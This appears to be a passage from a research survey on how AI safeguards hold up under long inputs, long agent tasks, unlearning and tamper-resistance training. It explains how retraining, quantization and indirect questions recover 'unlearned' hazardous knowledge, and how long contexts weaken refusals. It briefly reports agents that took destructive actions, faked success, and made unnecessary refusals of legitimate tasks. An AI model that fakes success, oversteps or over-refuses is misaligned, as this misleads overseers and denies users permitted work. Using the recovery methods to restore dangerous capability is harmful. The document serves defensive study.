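Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 mg and a model repeatedly recommends a dose. The error is the average squared distance from 10.

| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 mg | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 10 mg half the time, 14 mg the other half | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 6 mg half the time, 14 mg the other half | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |

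A model with a stable wrong goal should resemble the first row. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers used a version of the formula that compares probabilities instead of distances. Two other versions gave similar results.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models' errors became less consistent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

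As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they became slightly less consistent or stayed about the same. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, which the researchers take to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

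Averaging several answers reduces the variance in proportion to the number averaged, so the average of ten answers has about a tenth of the variance of one. But averaging cannot undo an action that an agent has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

### Disputes over error-incoherence

The blogger RobertM argued in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the paper's measure of incoherence differs from what most people mean by the word. A model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance would score as almost completely incoherent, even if it rarely made mistakes. RobertM also objected that in most of the experiments, errors became more consistent or stayed equally consistent as models got larger.

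In the comments on RobertM's post, people replying for the paper conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that the accompanying blog post had overstated some implications. They defended the central result about length, and said that errors became less consistent in two of the three settings where the paper compared systems by intelligence. One of those two was a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence and coherence, which is weak evidence about how models fail.

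*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answer options look plausible than a short one can. If so, answers from long attempts would vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. This would weaken the claim that models become less coherent as they reason, but users would still see less consistent errors in longer attempts. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

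The study cannot rule out that a future model could consistently pursue a wrong goal. Its main calculations require tasks with a known right answer, and the researchers believed none of their tasks had a badly specified reward. Hägele and colleagues did the work in the summer of 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated it on newer models. The result about length is reasonably solid for the systems they tested, but the result about size is too mixed to support a forecast.

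### Refusals in very long inputs

Long inputs affect safeguards as well as accuracy. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful and harmless agent tasks surrounded by up to 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of extra text, and in one case up to 800,000. They chose the simplest versions of the tasks, which all four models could solve without the extra text, so that any failure would be mainly due to length.

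GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks at first and nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens of random text added. Its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, so the rise in refusals isn't clear evidence of better safety. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. At 800,000 tokens the model refused less often than at 200,000, and its abilities continued to decline.

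Grok 4 Fast changed in the opposite direction. It refused about 80% of harmful tasks at first. At 200,000 tokens, it refused about 10% according to the paper's summary, or about half the original rate according to the main text. The drop in refusals did little damage at that length because the model could no longer complete even harmless tasks, although its developer advertised a limit of two million tokens.

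Intermediate lengths could be more dangerous, because the model may refuse less while it is still capable. Grok's refusals began to weaken after about 5,000 tokens, but its severe loss of ability came between 50,000 and 100,000. Its scores on harmful tasks stayed close to their original level over most of the range in between, so the experiment did not show a large increase in harm.

The other two models were steadier. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost about 10 points on harmless tasks, and its refusals jumped as the input approached the model's limit. GPT-5 kept refusing at a very high rate. The researchers accessed three of the models through an outside service that may have added its own safety filters, so some of the refusals may not have come from the models.

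A small share of refusals came after the agent had started the task. An agent that gathers private information before refusing may already have done some of the harm, even though a simple count would record a refusal.

### Refusals in long agent tasks

A long task need not involve a long input. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the amount of text a model can consider at once. An agent that regularly summarises its work can complete many steps without reading a long text.

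In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of many steps by placing 13 models in simulated workplaces where a user, sometimes a hostile one, made a series of requests. Conversations averaged 14.7 turns, and the right response could change along the way, for instance when permission to share a file expired. The researchers recorded what each model did as well as what it said, and distinguished correct refusals from unnecessary ones. The table gives percentages for five of the models.

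| Model | Unsafe actions completed | Correct refusals | Legitimate tasks completed | Unnecessary refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 78 | 94 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 67 | 72 | 17 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 71 | 97 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 26 | 69 | 30 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58 | 12 | 61 | 33 |

Mistral Large 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did badly both at avoiding unsafe actions and at accepting legitimate tasks, which suggests that they struggled to tell permitted requests from prohibited ones. Low caution alone would not explain this, because less cautious models should refuse fewer legitimate tasks. Excessive caution better explains the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which rarely did anything unsafe but completed only 72% of legitimate tasks.

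Some failures appeared only after several safe steps, so a short test would have missed them. The overall rates still do not show whether a model loses its safeguards or its useful abilities first. Finding out would require tracking both in the same model as a conversation gets longer.

A successful result can also hide a failed safeguard. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined agents on long tasks and found that some runs scored as solved included irreversible, destructive actions. Some agents also faked success. A developer who checked only whether the task was finished would miss both problems.

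### Where the three kinds of input agree and differ

Hostile prompts and long inputs both readily disrupt work that takes many steps. Jailbreaks harmed the biology research agent more than models answering single questions, and long inputs halved GPT-4.1-nano's score on simple agent tasks. The coin-seeking agents seem to be an exception, since they kept a skill that takes many steps. But they had practised it on a huge variety of levels, and the new levels differed only in the position of the coin.

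CoinRun agents repeatedly ran to the same wrong place, so nearly all of their error would count as bias on Hägele and colleagues' measure, whereas language models that reasoned for a long time mostly made scattered errors. These findings are compatible, because CoinRun's training levels contained a simple wrong goal that earned full reward, and the science and programming tests may have had no equivalent.

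Refusals do not change in a consistent way under pressure. A successful jailbreak overcomes them by definition, while long inputs raised the refusal rate in one model and lowered it in another. The effect of greater capability also varies. More capable Claude models kept more of their accuracy under attack, but larger models' errors on hard questions were not reliably more consistent.

None of the three kinds of input clearly weakened dangerous abilities more than useful ones. The evidence on long inputs came closest to a direct comparison, because Hadeliya and colleagues tested the same models on harmful and harmless tasks. At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original level, while its score on harmless tasks fell to half. The model also refused more often, which could explain the gap, and by 800,000 tokens the two scores were similar.

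## Experiments that remove dangerous knowledge after training

Unlearning tries to make a dangerous capability the first to fail by disabling it before anyone puts the model under pressure. A developer trains a finished model until it does badly on questions about, for example, pathogen engineering, then releases it with its other abilities mostly intact. Several methods achieve this at release, but a few dozen steps of retraining usually restores the capability, and compressing the model or asking indirect questions can expose knowledge that simple tests missed.

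### Raising one loss while holding another down

Every method needs a forget set, the text the model should lose, and most also use a retain set, the text on which it should stay competent. The most direct objective combines the prediction losses on the two:

total loss = α × loss on the retain set − loss on the forget set

where α sets how much weight the retained abilities get. Training lowers the total, so the model gets worse at predicting the forget set while staying good at the retain set. Researchers call the forgetting half gradient ascent, because it moves the weights up the slope of the loss, and the whole objective gradient difference.

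The forget loss has no upper limit, so training keeps raising it long after the model has effectively stopped producing the right word. The loss on that word is 4.6 when the model gives it a probability of 1%, 9.2 at 0.01%, and 13.8 at one in a million. The continued training damages everything else that uses the same weights.

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that gradient ascent briefly produced some forgetting, but the model then lost all general ability and wrote gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse. Li and colleagues saw similar damage when they tried to remove hazardous knowledge. LLMU, a method that includes gradient ascent, lowered Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP biology only from 65.5% to 59.5%, while the model's conversation rating fell from 7.33 to 1.00.

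### RMU scrambles internal signals

Each layer of a network passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced, trains a model so that hazardous text produces meaningless activations partway through:

1. The developer keeps an unchanged copy of the model and chooses a layer.
2. The developer draws a random direction u and multiplies it by a chosen number c. The result, c × u, is the target for all text in the forget set.
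3. The forget loss is the squared distance between this target and the model's activations on hazardous text.
4. The retain loss is the squared distance between the model's activations on harmless text and those of the unchanged copy.
5. Training lowers the forget loss plus α times the retain loss.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. A sentence about growing a virus produces (1, 3), and one about spreading it produces (4, −2). If the target, c × u, is (12, 16), training moves both pairs of activations towards (12, 16). When both reach it, the later layers receive the same input for either sentence and can't produce different answers. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) also describes a variant, Adaptive RMU, that scales the target to the size of the original activations.

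Li and colleagues obtained their Zephyr-7B scores with a related method called CUT. Its target is less arbitrary because it shifts the activations in the direction that separates a prompt about being a novice in a hazardous subject from one about being an expert. They needed to adjust only three layers, so the method took little enough compute to use on Yi-34B, which has 34 billion parameters. Yi-34B's score fell from 76.3% to 30.9% on WMDP biology and from 72.9% to 69.0% on MMLU. Its margin over guessing shrank by about 88% on hazardous biology and 8% on general knowledge.

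### NPO stops pushing once an answer is unlikely

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) works on the model's outputs. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimization (DPO) by keeping only the worse of the two answers that DPO compares. If p is the probability the model now gives to an answer in the forget set, and p₀ is the probability it gave before unlearning, the loss for that answer is

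(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a positive number the developer chooses. Unlike the objective for gradient ascent, this loss cannot fall below zero. Each training step is a gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight:

weight = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

With β = 1, the weight starts at 1 and falls to about 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to about 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. Training therefore pushes less against answers the model has already lost. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple statistical classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO.

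"Negative Preference Optimization: From Catastrophic Collapse to Effective Unlearning" tested NPO on TOFU, a set of 200 invented author biographies with 20 questions about each. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200, made it unlearn some of them, and checked whether a statistical test could distinguish its answers from those of a model that had never seen the forgotten authors. When 10% of the authors had to be forgotten, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that passed this test while preserving most of the model's general ability. With adjusted loss weights, it also passed at 50% and 90%.

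Adding the retain loss also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model replies fluently but wrongly, as a model that never knew the author would. Invented authors are an easier case than virology, because the model learned about them only in a brief round of fine-tuning and less of its other knowledge depends on them.

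### How quickly the knowledge returns

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues compared ten earlier defences by retraining the treated models on hazardous biology. The table shows how many training steps some of these models took, on average over three runs, to score above 60% on WMDP biology. The untreated model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and ELM is another unlearning method. If a model had not passed 60% after 510 steps, the table gives its final score.

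| Model | Score before retraining | Steps at learning rate 0.000001 | At 0.000005 | At 0.00001 | At 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Not reached (55.8%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2% | Not reached (50.6%) | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | Not reached (44.4%) | 223 | 70 | 50 |

At a learning rate of 0.00001, the RMU model went from near-random guessing to 63.4% in 30 steps. The untreated model needed 20 steps to pass the same mark because it started below 60%. By this measure, RMU added about ten steps to the attack. The step counts appear to be averages of multiples of ten, so a ten-step gap is close to the smallest the experiment could detect.

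The learning rate matters more than the choice of method. A developer who tested only the lowest rate would conclude that RMU, NPO and gradient difference all lasted 510 steps. At five times that rate, RMU lasted only 40. An attacker can try several rates and keep the best, so the relevant figure is the shortest time in each row. Gradient difference, the crudest of the four methods, lasted longest. TAR, designed to resist retraining, lasted 66 steps at each of the two highest rates.

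Part of every gain could be new learning, since even the untreated model improved. To estimate how much, we can look at a separate model whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove hazardous biology. At a learning rate of 0.00001, it reached only 47.6% after 510 steps, though at 0.00003 it passed 60% in 126 steps. The comparison is rough because this model started at 40.8% and differs in other ways, but it suggests that the unlearned models were mostly recovering knowledge they already had.

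### Why suppression looks like removal

An unlearning method that stops once the model's outputs are right can leave some of the underlying knowledge in the weights. Suppose a model's answer depends on the product of two weights, where a = 5 encodes a fact and b = 1 passes it on. Unlearning can set b to 0. The output is then the same as if the model had never learned the fact, but a is still 5. When training resumes, the gradient for b is proportional to a, so b recovers quickly. If both weights were zero, both gradients would be zero, and the model would have to rebuild the fact from other parts of the network.

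Tests that don't change a model's weights can miss this difference. Besides reading the model's internal activity, Li and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would extract a hazardous answer from Yi-34B. The search succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. They took this as a sign that unlearning persists under pressure. However, they tested only one biology question and one cybersecurity question, and they searched for prompts rather than retraining the model.

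In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone, treating Korean as the ability to remove. The English-only model showed how a model that had perfectly unlearned Korean should behave. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

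Next, they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model recovered its Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. The same thing happened when they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The hidden ability remained even when the models' behaviour matched perfectly, so no improvement in the target outputs would have removed it.

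### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

Distillation trains a student network to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher network gives to each possible next word. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a student that started from random weights and copied the English-only model later learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The student had no hidden knowledge of Korean to recover, and it learned little Korean from the teacher's outputs.

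The method still works when the teacher is an ordinary unlearned model. The teacher's weights may still contain a lot of Korean, but the student trains only on its outputs, where unlearning has suppressed the Korean. Lee and colleagues unlearned with three methods, including RMU and gradient difference, and distilled each resulting model into a fresh network. The students relearned substantially more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

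Distillation works less well when the teacher's unlearning was worse. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. MaxEnt, a method that trains the model to give every possible next word equal probability, left the teacher with 80% and 1.3%. Distillation after RMU gave weaker protection than distillation after MaxEnt.

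Starting from random weights means paying for training all over again. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model only partly and then repairs it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Here α runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which erases the model, and β sets the noise strength. With α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and a noise value of 0.2, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged unlearned one until it regains at least 95% of its performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once.

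More damage gave more protection but took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it.

Those results come from models with 100 and 300 million parameters and from abilities that are fairly easy to tell apart. The results on hazardous knowledge were less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version, with α = 0.25 and no noise, to the two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B. It slowed relearning on WMDP biology and cybersecurity under a range of retraining attacks, but MMLU scores fell 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance of protection and general ability. The researchers suspect they repaired the model too little, using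 text equal to only 0.015% of its original pretraining data.

For a leading model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, even 60% of the computation for a second training run is expensive for one safeguard. The method is much better value for developers who already distil large models into smaller ones to save running costs. They could apply unlearning before distilling and get most of the protection for little extra money.

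### When harmless skills use the same knowledge

CUT damaged the model's knowledge of the subjects closest to the ones it targeted, so Zephyr-7B lost introductory computer security as well as virology. This happened partly because the retain set consisted of general encyclopedia text. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless texts on biology and cybersecurity for the retain set, but found that unlearning worked better without them, because the model could learn what it was supposed to lose from text too close to the forget set. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefits would outweigh the loss of general ability.

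*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) identifies a related weakness in RMU, which disturbs activations regardless of which features they carry. This is a problem wherever hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap in a model's internal representations.

In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) tried to build protection for harmless knowledge into the unlearning method itself. The method runs harmless questions from a dual-use field through the model and finds the main directions of their activations. It then allows only weight changes that have no effect along those directions. For example, if harmless questions use only the first of two activations, unlearning can act only on the 1 when a hazardous question produces (3, 1), and has no effect when the question produces (3, 0).

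In the layers Ronchetti targeted, 95% of the variation in harmless activations fitted into 8% of the available dimensions on average, which left plenty of room for unlearning. The table shows his results from using small added matrices to unlearn cybersecurity in four models with three to four billion parameters.

| Model | Answers hazardous questions | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
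| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

Qwen refused hazardous questions much more often, but it retained nearly all of its knowledge about them. Ronchetti acknowledges that the method mostly strengthened refusals, even though its training data contained none. It had no effect on SmolLM3, which hardly ever refused before the training. In terms of which capabilities fail first, the method improved a safeguard but left the dangerous capability intact.

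Granite is the only model that clearly lost hazardous knowledge, and it lost nearly the same share of its general knowledge. Its margin over guessing fell by about 77% on WMDP and about 73% on MMLU, so there was almost no failure order.

All four models answered at least 99.8% of the matched harmless questions after unlearning, but this figure measures compliance, not accuracy. A model that could no longer explain correctly how to patch a vulnerability could still score 100%. Ronchetti also reports that Qwen's hazardous score did not recover over 100 steps of retraining, but there was little to recover because the score had fallen by only about one percentage point, or 23 questions out of 1,987.

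### Reaching a forgotten fact by another route

A model may fail to state a fact and still use it. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, using general knowledge and the Harry Potter books. If a model has unlearned that a historical figure was a citizen of France, they might ask which continent the person's country of citizenship is in, without mentioning France. The right answer requires the forgotten fact.

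They built six types of multi-step question and applied six unlearning methods to three models. Their measure of forgetting is

1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

so 100% means the model can no longer answer any of the questions. The table compares NPO and RMU on direct questions, on chains like the one about France, and on questions that require ruling out alternatives until one is left.

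| Method and model | Direct questions | Chains | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, Llama-3.1-8B | 71.9% | 60.6% | 31.4% |
| NPO, Qwen3-14B | 28.4% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| NPO, Qwen3-32B | 58.9% | 65.9% | 15.9% |
| RMU, Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 33.0% | 81.3% |
| RMU, Qwen3-14B | 17.7% | 21.5% | 14.3% |
| RMU, Qwen3-32B | 50.7% | 49.4% | 29.5% |

NPO looked far more successful on direct questions than on elimination questions in all three models. A developer who tested only direct questions, or only direct questions and chains, would have overestimated how much knowledge NPO removed. RMU does not show this pattern. After RMU, Llama seems to have lost the ability to answer elimination questions but could still answer most direct ones, which would be odd if RMU had removed the facts themselves. A model can also fail multi-step questions because its reasoning is damaged, so a high removal score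 on those questions can be a sign of collateral damage.

Qian and colleagues then tried to recover the answers that unlearning had blocked, without teaching the models anything. Two of their three techniques changed only how they obtained answers from the model. The third, quantization, restored 82% to 87% of the direct answers that NPO had suppressed. For RMU, it restored between 18% in the largest model and 59% in Llama. Answers to multi-step questions were easier to recover than direct answers in 40 of the 54 comparisons, though often by only a few points.

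None of these experiments involved weapons. The same leak could matter more for weapons knowledge, since someone planning an attack can ask about consequences and components without naming the removed fact. WMDP would detect this leak poorly if most of its questions can be answered from a single fact.

### Order at release and order under pressure

By the time a model is released, unlearning can have removed far more of its dangerous capability than of its harmless ones, as CUT did with Yi-34B. The gap is smaller when the harmless skill is closely related to the dangerous one. Performance in virology fell along with performance in hazardous biology, and Granite lost nearly all its capabilities together.

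Retraining then undoes the unlearning first, seemingly with little damage to the model's general ability. In Rosati and colleagues' comparison of RMU, NPO, ELM and gradient difference, no run more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Quantization can also undo unlearning, even without an attacker. Unlearning resists retraining better when the model is distilled into a fresh or damaged network, but so far the strong evidence for this concerns Korean and arithmetic.

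Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a developer of open-weight models, reach much the same judgement about such models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). They describe unlearning as obscuring hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, and cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. They add that even if removal were perfect, a model that learns well from its prompt could still use hazardous information that somebody pastes into the prompt.

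Unlearning is more promising for closed models, which Li and colleagues mainly had in mind. A company that keeps the weights can repeat the unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model and before deploying it, so the customer cannot retrain the final version. The company can also keep a version without unlearning for approved users, such as virologists and security testers, who need the skills that unlearning damages.

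## Experiments that make harmful retraining fail or damage the model

Unlearning removes capabilities from a model before release, but retraining usually restores them. With other defences, developers prepare the weights so that harmful fine-tuning either makes little progress or ruins the model's general ability as it succeeds. Several of these defences did well in their inventors' tests. When outside researchers trained for longer, most of the protection they tested wore off, although a few runs badly weakened the model.

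### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues proposed the idea in *Self-Destructing Models* (2022). The 2023 version cites Meta's Llama model, whose weights leaked online even though Meta had shared them only with approved users. Because licences and access rules can fail in this way, the researchers wanted a last layer of protection in the weights themselves.

They call the goal task blocking. A self-destructing model should adapt to desired tasks as easily as an ordinary pretrained model, but adapt so badly to a harmful task that an attacker would rather train a new model from scratch. An attacker can try many ways of adapting the model and keep the best, so the block has to hold against the best one. It can work by making the model need more harmful examples or more computation to learn the task. Training from scratch is cheap for a small classifier but very expensive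 for a leading language model, so a defence for such a language model could be useful even if it fell far short of this standard.

Their training method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), rehearses the attack before release:

1. A simulated attacker copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on the harmful task for K steps.
2. The developer averages the harmful loss over those steps.
3. The developer adjusts the original weights to make this average higher next time, while keeping the model good at the desired task.
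4. The cycle repeats, and the simulated attacker also learns to adapt better.

MLAC rehearses harmful training because two models can look equally safe at release but differ in how easily they can be retrained for harm. Suppose both have a harmful loss of 4, but five steps of harmful training lower one model's loss to 1 and the other's only to 3.5. A method that uses only the starting loss would rate them equally, whereas MLAC would rate the second as better.

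Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on a small model similar to BERT, an early language model. The harmful task was identifying a person's gender, and the desired task was identifying their profession. MLAC largely prevented the model from learning the harmful task without hurting its performance on the desired one. A simpler method, which trained against the harmful task without simulating retraining, did not make retraining much harder for an attacker.

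### Two strategies and four loss templates

By May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues had fifteen methods to compare, twelve of them from 2025 or later. They class twelve of the fifteen as anchoring, which tries to stop harmful training from making progress, and three as self-destruction, which lets the training proceed but makes the model's general capability collapse. MLAC was introduced in a paper titled "Self-Destructing Models", but it counts as anchoring because it tries to keep the harmful loss high.

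The fifteen methods follow four templates for the loss that the developer minimises before release. The symbol θ stands for the weights, L_h for the harmful loss and L_c for the capability loss. All four templates start from an ordinary alignment loss, L_align, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones well. The coefficients α, β and λ set how much each added term counts.

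| Template | Loss to minimise | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | max over δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ L_c(θ) | Stay aligned under the worst small disturbance δ |
| Information removal | L_align(θ) − β L_h(θ) + α R_purge(θ) | Do badly on harmful answers and scramble the internal activity behind them |
| Look-ahead | L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′) | Simulate an attack that turns θ into θ′, then penalise unwanted properties of θ′ |
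| Coupling trap | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | Tie progress on harmful data to losses on harmless data |

The disturbance δ can affect the weights or the model's internal activity. In the look-ahead template, the method is anchoring if the penalty R is high when the attacked model complies with harmful requests, and self-destruction if R is high when the attacked model still works on harmless text.

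SDD, one of the three self-destruction methods, creates its coupling trap using only training examples. It pairs harmful requests with high-quality but unrelated answers, so a question about poisons might get good advice on gardening. An attacker who later trains the model to comply with harmful requests has to undo this pairing, and doing so is supposed to damage the model's general ability to follow instructions.

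According to Zloczower and colleagues, all four templates prepare the model for a limited attacker, such as one who makes small changes or trains for a few steps. Nothing enforces the protection once the weights are public, and enough training can move the model outside the region the developer prepared.

### TAR and the choice of loss

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) adapted the simulated attacker to large language models. Its method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), assumes an attacker who can change every weight but has only enough computing power for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning. The paper leaves out attackers with a large share of the computing power used for the original pretraining, because they could train an unprotected model of their own.

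The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning or refusal training, and then repeats this cycle:

1. Choose several attacks from a prepared set and apply each to a copy of the model.
2. On every attacked copy, compute a tamper-resistance loss, which is low if the safeguard survived.
3. Take the gradient of that loss at the attacked copy and apply it to the original weights.
4. In the same update, train the original model to predict harmless text and to keep its internal activity on that text close to what it was before.

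TAR applies the attacked copy's gradient to the original weights as an approximation. An exact calculation would have to trace how each change to the original weights alters every later step of the attack, which would take a lot of computation. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed amount added to the weights, so it assumes that any change to the original weights shifts the attacked copy's weights equally.

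The choice of loss made a large difference. MLAC used the attacker's loss with the sign reversed, so the developer's objective was to make harmful text as hard to predict as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried a version of this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode during the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the attacker recovered quickly and the loss stayed low at later steps.

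For hazardous knowledge, they switched to entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. With four equally likely words, the entropy is about 1.39, the maximum for four words. If the model is certain of one word, the entropy is zero. Entropy has a maximum, so the developer gains nothing by making a single number enormous. After enough training, this version blocked the simulated attacker at every step.

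TAR was tested against up to 26 attacks that varied the data, optimizer, learning rate and batch size, and was compared with 12 other safeguards. It withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning and resisted far better than the alternatives at a similar MMLU score. Some of the 26 attacks were included because they had broken earlier versions of the method. This is good practice, but it means the final version had already been improved against part of the test.

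Later tests gave less favorable results. According to Zloczower and colleagues, Xiangyu Qi and others repeated the evaluations of TAR and of RepNoise, an information-removal method, and found that changing the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule or the data was enough to overturn the original conclusions. TAR also failed quickly at high learning rates in the retraining comparison by Rosati and colleagues.

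### SEAM and opposed gradients

Making harmful training slower still leaves the attacker with a gradient that points towards success. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, try to make every step along that gradient damage the rest of the model. Their method, SEAM, minimises

unlearning loss + α × refusal loss + β × cos(g_a, g_b)

where g_a is the gradient on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on harmless ones. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so training pushes them apart. The unlearning loss makes harmful answers harder to relearn, which forces the attacker to take more damaging steps. The refusal loss keeps the model stable and teaches it to decline harmful requests.

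Suppose a model has two weights, a harmful gradient of (1, 0) and a harmless gradient of (−0.8, 0.6), so the cosine between the gradients is −0.8. An attacker's step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights by (−0.1, 0) and raises the loss on harmless text by about 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If the harmless gradient were (0.8, 0.6), the same step would lower that loss by about 0.08, improving the model on both harmful and harmless text.

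Minimising the cosine exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights. Wang and colleagues estimate them by comparing gradients at two nearby points. Even so, training took about three times as long as without the cosine term.

Each attack retrained Llama-2-7B on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps and was repeated 20 times with different seeds. Harmfulness is a classifier's average rating of the model's answers to dangerous requests. General ability is the average score on four multiple-choice tests, where a collapsed model scores about 25%.

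| Attacker's learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: general ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0% | 51.6% | 5.0% | 50.8% |
| 0.00002 | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

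SEAM kept refusing after gentle attacks, while harsh ones made it answer in strings of disconnected words. The undefended model became harmful without losing general ability, so clumsy training alone does not explain SEAM's collapse. The defense depended on the cosine term. With that term at a hundredth of its usual strength, the attack at a learning rate of 0.0001 produced 67.5% harmfulness and left general ability at 47.3%.

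Longer training did not help the attacker either. At a learning rate of 0.000001, harmfulness reached 9.9% after 12,500 steps while general ability fell to 39.2%, and by 50,000 steps the model had collapsed. Harmfulness also stayed below 10% when attackers tried to preserve general ability.

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%. None of their main attacks on Llama-2 met that standard, but a few results elsewhere in the paper did. A defended 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached 17.5% harmfulness with general ability at 40.4%, and an 8-billion-parameter one reached 12.6% and 35.5%. Both harmfulness scores are far below those of the undefended models, which reached about 78%.

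SEAM gave almost no protection against an attack that changes the weights without harmful fine-tuning. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 99% on the undefended model. Training SEAM on 500 more varied refusals cut the rate to 36%. A defense against one form of tampering therefore needs a separate safeguard against the others.

### CTRAP and collapse on a simulated step

In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-2 models protected by two unlearning methods. The models resisted harmful training at first, but after about 400 steps they were as harmful as an undefended model. The researchers attribute this to the models' general ability to learn, which unlearning leaves intact, so they try to make harmful training destroy that ability.

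CTRAP, short for "collapse trap", minimises

L_align(θ) + λ × collapse loss(θ − α × ∇L_h(θ))

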